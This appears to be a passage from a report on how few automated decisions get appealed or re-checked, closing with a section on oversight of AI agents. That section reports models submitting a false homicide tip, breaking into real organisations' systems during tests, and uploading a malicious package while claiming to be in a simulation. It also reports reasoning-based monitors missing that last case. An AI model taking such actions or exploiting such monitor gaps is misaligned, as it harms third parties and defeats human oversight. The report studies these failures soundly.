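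Human reviewers in the study made an average of 4.9 checks in the cases they decided for the seller and 2.0 in the others. Du and colleagues argue that second reviewers often reverse a decision because they have done more checking, rather than because they reason better from the same file. In one example, the marketplace had penalised a seller after a customer received food three months past its date. Over 107 days and several rounds of appeal, reviewers looked at stock records, confirmed how a warehouse stored the goods and contacted the supplier. They concluded it was an isolated incident, one defect in 4,523 transactions. A model that could only reread the complaint would have had no basis for changing the decision.

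The independence of a language model's review depends on which model is used and what evidence it has, as well as on whether a person takes part. Suppose a language model wrongly refuses 100 people. A reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes, whatever their cause, leaves 20 of them without a remedy. A second copy of the same model with the same file may confirm nearly all 100 refusals, because whatever misled the first copy will mislead the second. A different model would help if it made different mistakes, but models trained on similar data may share many of them. New evidence should help more, provided the reviewing system can obtain it and the institution lets the reviewer reach a different answer.

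The problem is milder when a language model only prepares the file for a human reviewer. A summary can save the reviewer an hour, but the reviewer may never learn about a document it left out. An institution could reduce this risk by having reviewers read a random share of files in full before seeing the summaries, and by recording how often the full file and the summary lead to different decisions.

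The Digital Services Act's rule against fully automated complaint decisions and Colorado's definition of meaningful human review would both allow a language model to prepare a case for a human to decide. But both would be hard to enforce against an employee who reads only the model's draft and clicks to approve it, because the record would show a human decision.

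## Why so few decisions are challenged or checked

In most of the records so far, people formally challenged fewer than a fifth of the decisions against them, and institutions seldom re-examined the rest. Much of the reason is that a challenge often takes more effort than it seems worth to the affected person, and a check often costs the institution more than it saves, even when the person and the institution, taken together, would benefit.

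### Many people object, but few file an appeal

KFF (2023) interviewed 3,605 insured American adults about problems using their health insurance. In *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*, Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues (2023) examined the 18% whose insurer had refused in the past year to pay for care they thought it covered. Of these, 69% did not know whether they had a right to appeal, 86% did not know which government agency could help, and 15% filed a formal appeal.

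But 84% had done something about their biggest insurance problem, such as phoning the insurer or asking a doctor for help. That problem wasn't always the denial, since people with a denied claim had about four kinds of problem that year on average. Still, a low appeal rate doesn't mean that people accept the decisions, because many object in ways that appeal statistics don't count.

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* has a much higher figure. In its 2025 survey of privately insured adults under 65, about half of those whose household had a denial said they had appealed. Part of the difference probably comes from what people call an appeal. A man recovering from shoulder surgery told the researchers that he planned to appeal by asking his physiotherapist to resubmit the request with better wording. The insurer might well record that as a new request.

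Many of those who did not appeal thought it would make no difference. Others doubted that they had the right, or didn't know whom to contact. Pessimism about appealing had some basis, since a third of people who challenged a refusal of prior authorization were refused again, while 30% got the care approved and a quarter got approval for a different kind of care. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse about four fifths of appealed denials, so not appealing one of those may more often be a mistake, although people who don't appeal may also have weaker cases.

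Lack of awareness is probably the easiest of these obstacles to remove. Many US states have a consumer assistance programme that helps patients appeal. Only 3% of people with insurance problems had contacted one, though when KFF asked all insured adults whether they would use such a programme, 79% thought it at least somewhat likely. Pollitz and colleagues report that referrals rose in Connecticut after the state required insurers to put a plain notice about its programme on the front page of every denial.

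Even a well-informed patient may be unable to have a denial reviewed by anyone outside the insurer. According to the Commonwealth Fund, federal rules limit independent review to denials based on medical necessity, which one study put at 5% of all denials.

### What a challenge costs the person

Public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term "administrative burden" for the effort of dealing with the state. They divide it into learning costs (finding out that a right exists and how to use it), compliance costs (forms, documents, travel and waiting) and psychological costs (stress, stigma and a loss of control). In their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*, they argue that governments often impose these costs deliberately, and that they are hardest on people with the least money, education and health.

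English homelessness law makes it unusually easy to ask for a review. Someone whom a council refuses to house only has to ask within 21 days, without citing any law, and a more senior official must then reconsider the whole case. Cowan, Dymond and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsidering Mandatory Reconsideration*, surveyed councils five times about how many requests they received. In the first half of 2014, 61% of the councils that replied had received five or fewer. Councils turned down 57,520 applicants that year. England has a little over 300 councils, so the average was about 90 per council every six months, though big cities had far more than rural districts.

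In an earlier study, Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday examined why so few people challenge decisions, drawing on about a year of fieldwork at each of two councils. Ng (2020) explains their terms in *Public and Private Realms of the Administrative Justice System*. "Grievance apathy" means that most people with a grievance never pursue it. "Appeal fatigue" means that those who do complain rarely go beyond the first stage. "Applicant fatigue" means that homeless people are too exhausted by everything else in their lives, often including whatever made them homeless, to dispute a decision. Ng adds that some people let the decision go as one more thing that happened in a bad period.

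This has little to do with whether the council was right. If exhaustion keeps people from appealing, many people with good cases won't appeal, and Shavell's hope that appeals separate the wrongly refused from the rightly refused seems weak for this group.

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues describe the same burdens in more detail in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (2024). They interviewed 20 applicants for land deeds near Chennai in India and six applicants for housing assistance near Boston, along with lawyers, charity workers and officials. None of the decisions were automated, but obstacles such as missed letters and fear of officials could just as easily stop someone from challenging an automated decision.

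In Boston, applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority. One woman had checked on her application regularly for about a decade when she found that the authority had taken her name off the list. Staff told her to reapply. So few people replied to letters warning of a likely refusal that one official wondered whether they were getting them, even though the authority used certified mail. A colleague waited a few extra days before sending a refusal to someone in a homeless shelter, and translated letters for people she knew did not speak English, but applicants whose files went to someone else could not count on this help.

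Another Boston applicant, an immigrant from El Salvador, won her appeal because a case manager persuaded her to file it and guided her through it. She still didn't understand why the authority had refused her. She said she wouldn't appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't want to bother anybody.

The villagers near Chennai had more to fear from officials than the Boston applicants did. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. Even so, the villagers were more willing to challenge decisions, usually as a group. Charity workers from their own community went with them to meetings and had officials sign dated copies of each application, so that nobody could later deny receiving it.

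Karusala and colleagues recruited many of their participants through charities, lawyers and case managers. People who face a refusal without such help are therefore probably underrepresented, and they probably give up more often.

Procedural rules can burden people who challenge a decision, beyond the paperwork involved. The UK's immigration inspectorate examined the Home Office's internal reviews of visa and residence decisions in Tuckett (2026), *An inspection of Administrative Reviews*. If an applicant leaves the country, or asks for their passport back to travel, the Home Office treats the review as withdrawn. For example, a student whose mother falls ill abroad would have to choose between visiting her and contesting the refusal.

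### Access to evidence in 168 legal cases

Few people take a challenge to an automated decision as far as a court or regulator, and those who do are unusual. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about how the system worked. It counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment or injunction in the challengers' favour, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

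| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still undecided | Success rate among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Of the resolved cases with full or partial access, 93% succeeded. The only case that succeeded without access involved California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of claimants out of their benefits in 2021. The agency relented because of public outcry and pressure from legislators, not because of a legal argument.

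Stewart says the contrast between 93% and 9% is almost certainly due to selection effects, so it does not measure how much evidence helps a case. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they cannot prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in cases that look strong, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the matter. Well-funded litigants such as government agencies had evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, so that group has no cases without evidence for comparison.

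Stewart also coded every case alone. Stewart recoded 50 of them two weeks later and gave the same answer on access for 47, which shows consistency but not that another person would have agreed. One coding rule is particularly worrying because it makes the measure of access partly depend on the merit of the case. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Plaintiffs with a good case find it easier to be specific.

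The six cases that failed despite full access were all lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart argues that the plaintiffs had the evidence and lost because of Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. But courts dismissed these suits before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so they don't seem to have had full access. Counting them as cases without access would make the success rates 101 of 103 with access and 1 of 17 without. That would sharpen the contrast, but the cases would no longer show that people can have full evidence and still lose.

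Explanations made no visible difference. In four cases the plaintiffs had a detailed explanation from the organisation but no evidence to test it against, and all four lost. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the result fits the example of the woman whose insurer tells her why it refused a scan but gives her doctor nothing to check.

Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves. In an invented example, hiring software gives a 58-year-old woman a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. She now has something specific to put in an appeal, and she got it without a lawyer or access to the code. The employer would have to keep the version of the software that rejected her. The employer might also be tempted to make the test version behave better than the real one.

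### What a review is worth to the institution

An institution that re-examines a decision has to pay for the reviewer's time. Let *p* be the chance that the decision is wrong, *L* the part of the resulting loss that falls on the institution, and *c* the cost of the review. If a review always finds and corrects the error, the institution gains from it when

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an online marketplace suspends a seller. There is a 10% chance that the suspension was a mistake, in which case it costs her $1,000 in income. The marketplace bears 5% of that, or $50, because it sometimes has to pay compensation. A review costs $40.

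- For the marketplace, the expected benefit is 0.10 × $50 = $5, which is less than $40.
- For the marketplace and the seller together, it is 0.10 × $1,000 = $100, which is more than $40.

The marketplace doesn't review the suspension because it would lose $35 on average by doing so, even though the marketplace and the suspended user would together be $60 better off. It would review the suspension if it had to bear more than 40% of the loss from a wrongful one, if a review cost less than $5, or if it could pick out suspensions that were more than 80% likely to be wrong. The last condition may be one reason an institution can re-check almost no decisions at random yet reverse most of the well-documented appeals it receives.

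The value of a review also depends on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only half, the joint benefit drops to $50 and the review is still just worthwhile. Below 40%, the review costs more than the joint benefit.

The incentive is weaker still for an insurer or a benefit agency, because correcting a wrongful refusal means paying the claim. Unless fines, compensation or lost customers would cost more than the claim, it saves money by leaving the mistake alone. The joint gain is also harder to calculate here, because the payment only transfers money, and the gain comes from the eviction or untreated illness it prevents. When an agency pays someone by mistake, it bears the whole loss, so it has a strong incentive to check. HMRC expected its Child Benefit checks to save £14 for every £1 they cost, whereas its compensation for wrongly suspended payments had come to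 about 23p for each eligible family by April 2026.

The model wrongly assumes that an institution acts as a single decision-maker that carefully weighs costs. Many officials want to get cases right whatever the expense, and the law requires institutions to offer some reviews. Managers may also care more about their own budget and performance figures than about what a mistake eventually costs the whole organisation.

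### Targets and budgets

In 2017, responding to a freedom of information request, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions disclosed two measures it used to monitor mandatory reconsiderations: staff were to clear 90% on time, and "80% of the original decisions are to be upheld". Disability Rights UK's *DWP has 80% targets for refusing benefit reconsiderations* (2017) called the 80% measure appalling and noted that reviewers had upheld 87.5% of decisions in the year to March. The Independent's *Department for Work and Pensions 'has outrageous target' to reject 80%* also reported criticism from a former judge.

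The department denied that the 80% was a target. *Social Security Benefits* (Newton, 2017), a minister's answer to Parliament, described it as an internal measurement that showed where first decisions might not be good enough. That may have been the intention, but a reviewer who learns that managers want to see 80% upheld could still conclude that reversals are unwelcome. The figure is also a poor measure of first decisions, because careless reviewers who uphold everything make those decisions look excellent. The accuracy rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had much the same weakness.

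It is plausible that the measure changed outcomes, but this is a single case, and the published figures do not show whether it did. Reviewers upheld 81.9% of decisions from April to October 2017, according to an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. That is lower than the year before, but the two figures may cover different benefits. The measure did not apply to Personal Independence Payment, so a better test would be to compare that benefit with the others before and after the department introduced the measure.

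There is more to go on when it comes to cost. Tomlinson and Thomas (2019), in *A Different Tale of Judicial Power*, compared internal reviews with tribunal appeals, mostly using figures from 2015–16:

| | Cost per case | Average time | Challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social security, internal review | £80 | 13 days | 15% |
| Social security, tribunal | £592 | 125 days | 61% |
| Immigration, internal review | about £80 | 15 days | 18% |
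| Immigration, tribunal | £707 | 230 days | 49% |

A government that wants to save money will prefer the £80 review. About 300 officials handled roughly 1.5 million benefit reconsiderations between 2013 and 2017, or five to six each per working day. Tomlinson and Thomas report that claimants and tribunal judges doubted how thorough these reconsiderations were, and that many advisers saw them as a formality.

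When the department made reconsideration compulsory in 2013, claimants who wanted a tribunal had to apply twice instead of once. Appeals were 73% lower in 2014–15 than in the previous year. The department took this as evidence that it was settling disputes earlier. Robert Martin, who had been the senior judge of these tribunals, worried that people with "winnable cases" were dropping out between the two stages. Both probably happened. Appeals also fell partly because a contractor's early departure had slowed health assessments, so there were fewer first decisions to appeal against.

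Despite its low success rate, internal review costs less than a tribunal for each benefit decision changed. Dividing cost by success rate gives about £530 for internal review and £970 for a tribunal. The tribunal also gets harder cases, because the department has already corrected some of the obvious mistakes. But an institution that controls its own review can let it deteriorate.

That seems to have happened at the Home Office. It replaced most immigration appeals with internal review under a 2014 act and promised an answer within 28 days. Earlier inspections found that it mostly kept this promise. It abandoned the standard in 2021, and a review can now take 12 months or more, according to the government's website. Tuckett reports the previous chief inspector's view that the system had gone "to the bottom of the pile" when the Home Office allocated resources.

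Border Force reviews, which concern people whose permission the Home Office cancels when they arrive, still typically take less than 28 days. Under the cost model, the expense of delay could explain this. The Home Office may have to detain or accommodate someone at the border, so it pays for every day of delay, whereas an applicant who waits at home costs it almost nothing. However, a separate team handles the border cases and may be better run.

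### Other pressures on institutions

New York City's consumer department, which relied mostly on complaints about hiring software, found one violation among 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. This is fairly strong evidence that the department's approach missed problems, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a lack of motivation or a lack of expertise.

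Medicare Advantage plans, which are subject to automatic referral to an outside reviewer, have reversed a much larger share of appealed denials than Medicaid insurers, which are not. Automatic referral may not explain the gap, because the two programmes differ in many other ways and UnitedHealth's Medicaid plans had a similarly high reversal rate without it.

The evidence on liability, publicity and fear of precedent comes only from individual cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued through hundreds of tribunal losses, each of which cost the government one person's debt. It ended after the government conceded a case in a court whose ruling would apply to everyone. Officials accepted the tribunal losses and never appealed, which may have been because they feared a precedent or because they hadn't read the rulings. HMRC stopped opening new Child Benefit enquiries within two weeks of the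 first press report, but it may already have been about to stop.

Institutions see publicity as a drawback of outside appeals, though someone with a grievance might see it as an advantage. New Zealand's guidance for people who draft laws, *Creating a system of appeal, review, and complaint*, recommends internal review as a way to correct mistakes "without the cost and publicity" of an outside appeal, but warns that it is no substitute for considering a right of appeal.

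The platforms that let Appeals Centre Europe issue default decisions against them also fit the model. They can ignore the rulings, so losing does them very little harm, while finding the deleted post would take some effort.

### Reasons to limit review

Institutions also have respectable reasons for not reviewing more decisions. Most of the decisions may be right, which raises the cost of finding each mistake. About 12% of US unemployment denials are wrong, so an agency that reviewed every denial at $40 each would spend about $330 for each mistake it found. Whether that is too much depends on how much the mistake harms the claimant, and it may be worth spending for someone about to miss a rent payment.

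Besides costing money, reviews take officials away from new claims. If an office with ten officials moves two of them from new claims to reviews, and the others work no faster, it will decide a fifth fewer new claims. People waiting for a first decision may need help as badly as those asking for a review. Claimants also care about speed. Tomlinson and Thomas note that a student who appeals to a tribunal over a visa may win months after the course has started, while an internal review could settle the matter in 15 days, at least before the Home Office's backlog.

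Easy appeals also attract hopeless cases and abuse. The duplicate complaints about credit files are one example, and some of the users YouTube barred from complaining may be another. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, quoted by openparliament.ca, wanted a "substantial" fee for immigration reviews so that only people with good reasons would apply.

A refundable fee can discourage weak cases without doing much harm to strong ones. The Home Office charges £80 for a review and normally refunds it if the review leads it to withdraw the decision. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant has an 80% chance of winning and a rightly refused one has a 10% chance. The fee then costs the wrongly refused applicant £16 on average and the rightly refused one £72. This works only if reviews are accurate enough to distinguish the two, and if the wrongly refused applicant has £80 to spare while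 waiting. The UK charges no fee to benefit claimants, who often don't have money to spare.

In 2014, 82% of the councils that answered Cowan and colleagues said internal reviews improved the quality of their first decisions, up from 71% in 2003. Councils with more reviews, and those where lawyers represented more of the applicants, were slightly more likely to say this. If the councils are right, a review can help people who never ask for one, and even a system that very few applicants use may be worth having. But these are the opinions of managers who run the reviews, and Cowan and colleagues had no independent measure of whether decisions got better.

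Learning also requires someone to tell the original decision-maker what went wrong. When inspectors first looked at the Home Office's reviews in 2015 and 2016, they found that neither the reviewers nor the original decision-makers received systematic feedback about cases that applicants later challenged successfully in court.

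## Early evidence from AI agents: how much of their work is checked afterwards

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like run programs, fill in web forms and send messages. An automated refusal is usually a single decision that comes with a letter, but an agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, most of them without a letter being sent.

Suppose a landlord asks an AI agent to answer a reference request for a former tenant. The agent searches the landlord's email, confuses her with someone who stopped paying rent, and sends a bad reference. The landlord sees only a note that the task is finished. The former tenant loses the flat she applied for and never learns why, so she can't challenge the reference, and the landlord has no reason to check what the agent sent.

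The record of automated decisions suggests four predictions about agents:

- Review that waits for complaints, or fire-alarm oversight, will miss harms to people who don't know they were harmed.
- Users will check less as agents do more work and earn more trust.
- Outside reviewers who get their evidence from the developer will miss things that the developer's own staff can see.
- Developers will check most where a mistake would cost them something, as the cost model implies.

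Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has published a good deal about their mistakes. Other companies' agents and their users may behave differently.

### How often users approve or interrupt

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks the user by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The software developer and blogger Willison agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour.

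The newsletter Resilient Cyber puts the approval rate for AI agents' requests at 93%. Automation bias could explain a rate that high, but so could requests that are nearly always reasonable. Someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the approved requests to find out which.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has better data on what users do as they gain experience. It covers interactive use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. A "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

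| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action through automatically | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | around 9% |

Automatic approval doubles as users gain experience, as the prediction about trust implies, but interruptions also become more common. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but part of the increase may occur because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it.

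Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they supply information or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. Nobody has published how many turns needed a correction.

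The comparison between new and experienced users also has a selection effect. People who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so less checking may have been sensible in this case.

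Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) made by agents that its customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many. The 73% includes any kind of human involvement, not just checking. Claude classified the calls, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Customers may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

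Only 0.8% of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But if such actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, though, so most tasks would have none and some would have many.

### Code that nobody reads

There is no reliable published figure for how much AI-written code programmers merge into the main version of a program without anyone reading it.

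The closest available measurements define checking differently. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 sets of changes that programmers had made with Claude Code and proposed to 157 open-source projects. The projects accepted 83.8% of them, and 54.9% of the accepted ones needed no further modification, so about 46% of all proposals were merged exactly as submitted. A maintainer may still have read every line of these and found nothing to change. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a January 2026 report. Only 48% said they always checked AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). The other 52% range from people who nearly always check to people who hardly ever do.

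A project's records can show that someone clicked "approve", but not whether they read the code first. Insurers' databases likewise don't show whether an employee read the case before signing off a refusal. Planting known faults would test whether these reviewers catch errors, too.

### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near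 the street named on the page, although the page did not describe the killer.

The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified them on 7 October. That is 81 days after the tip, which is closer to three months than two.

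The case closely fits the prediction about complaints. The police could not complain about a message they hadn't read. A detective who had read it would have seen an unhelpful witness, not a faulty model, and anyone the detective then questioned would have had even less idea where the suspicion came from. A spam filter prevented the harm, and Anthropic's review played no part in that.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups the tip with cases in which models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and worked around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access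 for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can roughly check this for the Philadelphia tip, because the police have described what happened to it. The other cases are hard to check because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

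The disclosure is also some evidence against a very cynical version of the cost model, because nobody had complained about the tip and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out.

### What METR could and could not see

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several parts of these reports. As in external review of a single decision, the institution under review holds most of the evidence.

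In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. They called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked solely from the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which included passages the public could not read, and did not use the underlying logs or interview staff. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

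Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that were missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

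METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. It had also reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same subject, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

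| Subject of METR's review | Evidence METR used | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | the report and some non-public material | the report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| Misalignment, August report | the internal report only | risk probably low, but the report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment |
| Automated research, August report | a private version of the report and extensive non-public data | risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

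The three reviews don't establish that more access leads to more disagreement, because their subjects and models differed and METR was critical in all of them, including the one for which it had the least evidence. They do support the narrower claim that what METR could assess depended on what Anthropic showed it. METR could judge whether the argument was convincing when it had one internal document, and could form its own view of whether the models had reached the threshold when it had data on Anthropic's research.

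METR's greater access did not extend to the public. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers have to trust its judgement about evidence they can't see, much of which had several plausible interpretations.

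METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions that it marked. Companies may redact more when a review touches on their research methods, which competitors would like to know, than when it concerns only safety.

Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not usually make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly verify or refute. An examiner of unemployment denials can compare each one with a rule, but a reviewer has no settled method for measuring whether a model might someday undermine human control. Giving the reviewer more files helps but does not provide such a method.

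Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

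METR does seem to lack authority over Anthropic. It can publish a criticism, but it can't order Anthropic to change anything, much as the dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act can't make a platform restore a post. Yet METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic in its reviews, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the reviews are no check at all.

Preparing for outside review can also uncover incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that an earlier search had missed. It contained another serious incident, from January.

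### Where developers look

Anthropic began that earlier search after OpenAI revealed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that the disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs, and that it found Claude had gained access to real systems at three organisations. After it also found the January incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

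The timing fits the prediction that developers check where they bear the loss, because public attention had made an undiscovered intrusion much more damaging to Anthropic. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that Anthropic had just learned such incidents were possible. A careful company would then look for more of them, regardless of how much missing one would hurt it.

Self-interest does not guarantee good coverage either. Anthropic presumably had strong reasons to monitor its agents, but its August report has a section on an instance of what Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* calls "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources".

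A fair test would compare how closely developers monitor the agents they use internally with how closely they monitor customers' agents that could harm third parties. Even a large gap would have more than one explanation, because customers have a legitimate interest in keeping their work private.

### What incident-reporting laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over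 $1 billion in damage. They also include a model using deception against its developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The false tip falls well short of this definition. The deadline would not have helped much either, because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. A developer that rarely examines its logs discovers fewer incidents to report.

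New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" since August 2025. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and major disruption of critical infrastructure.

No official count from any of these laws seems to be public yet. California's office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals from January 2027. For now, the public has to rely on collections of press reports and on what companies choose to disclose, such as the six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour that OpenAI published in September.

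The OECD runs one such collection. Its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the three intrusions to misconfigured test environments. That was close to Anthropic's first explanation, which the company revised eight days after the entry's date. A register built from early reports can easily preserve an institution's first account of its own mistake after the institution has revised it.

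The available counts also measure different things. Anthropic found three incidents involving six of its 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. Digital Trends cites another figure from the institute, 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

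The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and tested Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards against misuse. Many of the runs in Anthropic's search may never have reached the internet, and Anthropic counted only break-ins, not every action outside the rules. Neither rate describes what happens when an ordinary customer uses an agent.

### Logs that software can read

Agents' work should be easier to review than that of most systems in the earlier record, because an agent usually leaves a transcript of each command it ran, the results, and often the reasoning it wrote down along the way. A benefit office, by comparison, may have only a code and a date to explain a refusal. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents left a great deal of such evidence. In one OpenAI case, monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes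 and a person began to review it three minutes later, although stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Software can also read far more transcripts than any human team could. Anthropic's wider search first scanned the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reported in September that the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. No appeal system or random re-check in the earlier record has coverage close to this.

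If every developer did this continuously, the prediction that review will miss victims who don't know they were harmed could turn out to be wrong. The woman with the bad reference would not need to complain, because software could compare the reference with the landlord's emails and detect that it described someone else.

A search that reads everything can still miss incidents. Finding four known incidents again is a weak test, because a method that missed a quarter of such incidents would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The first scan also looked only for signs of internet access, so it would miss harms that left no such signs.

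The first reader can also repeat the agent's mistake. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while writing repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning. These monitors caught the other incidents but missed this one because they accepted the claim that it was a simulation. A separate set of live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Language models that review appeals against other models' decisions can also repeat those models' mistakes.

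Reviewers can disagree about what happened even when the log is complete. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models had written that they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September, after experiments that re-ran parts of the same transcripts with altered evidence, it had concluded that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly. It also acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model wrote.

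### Work that software can check completely

A reviewer can check some work without sampling or interpreting anything. For a machine-checked proof, a comparatively simple program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

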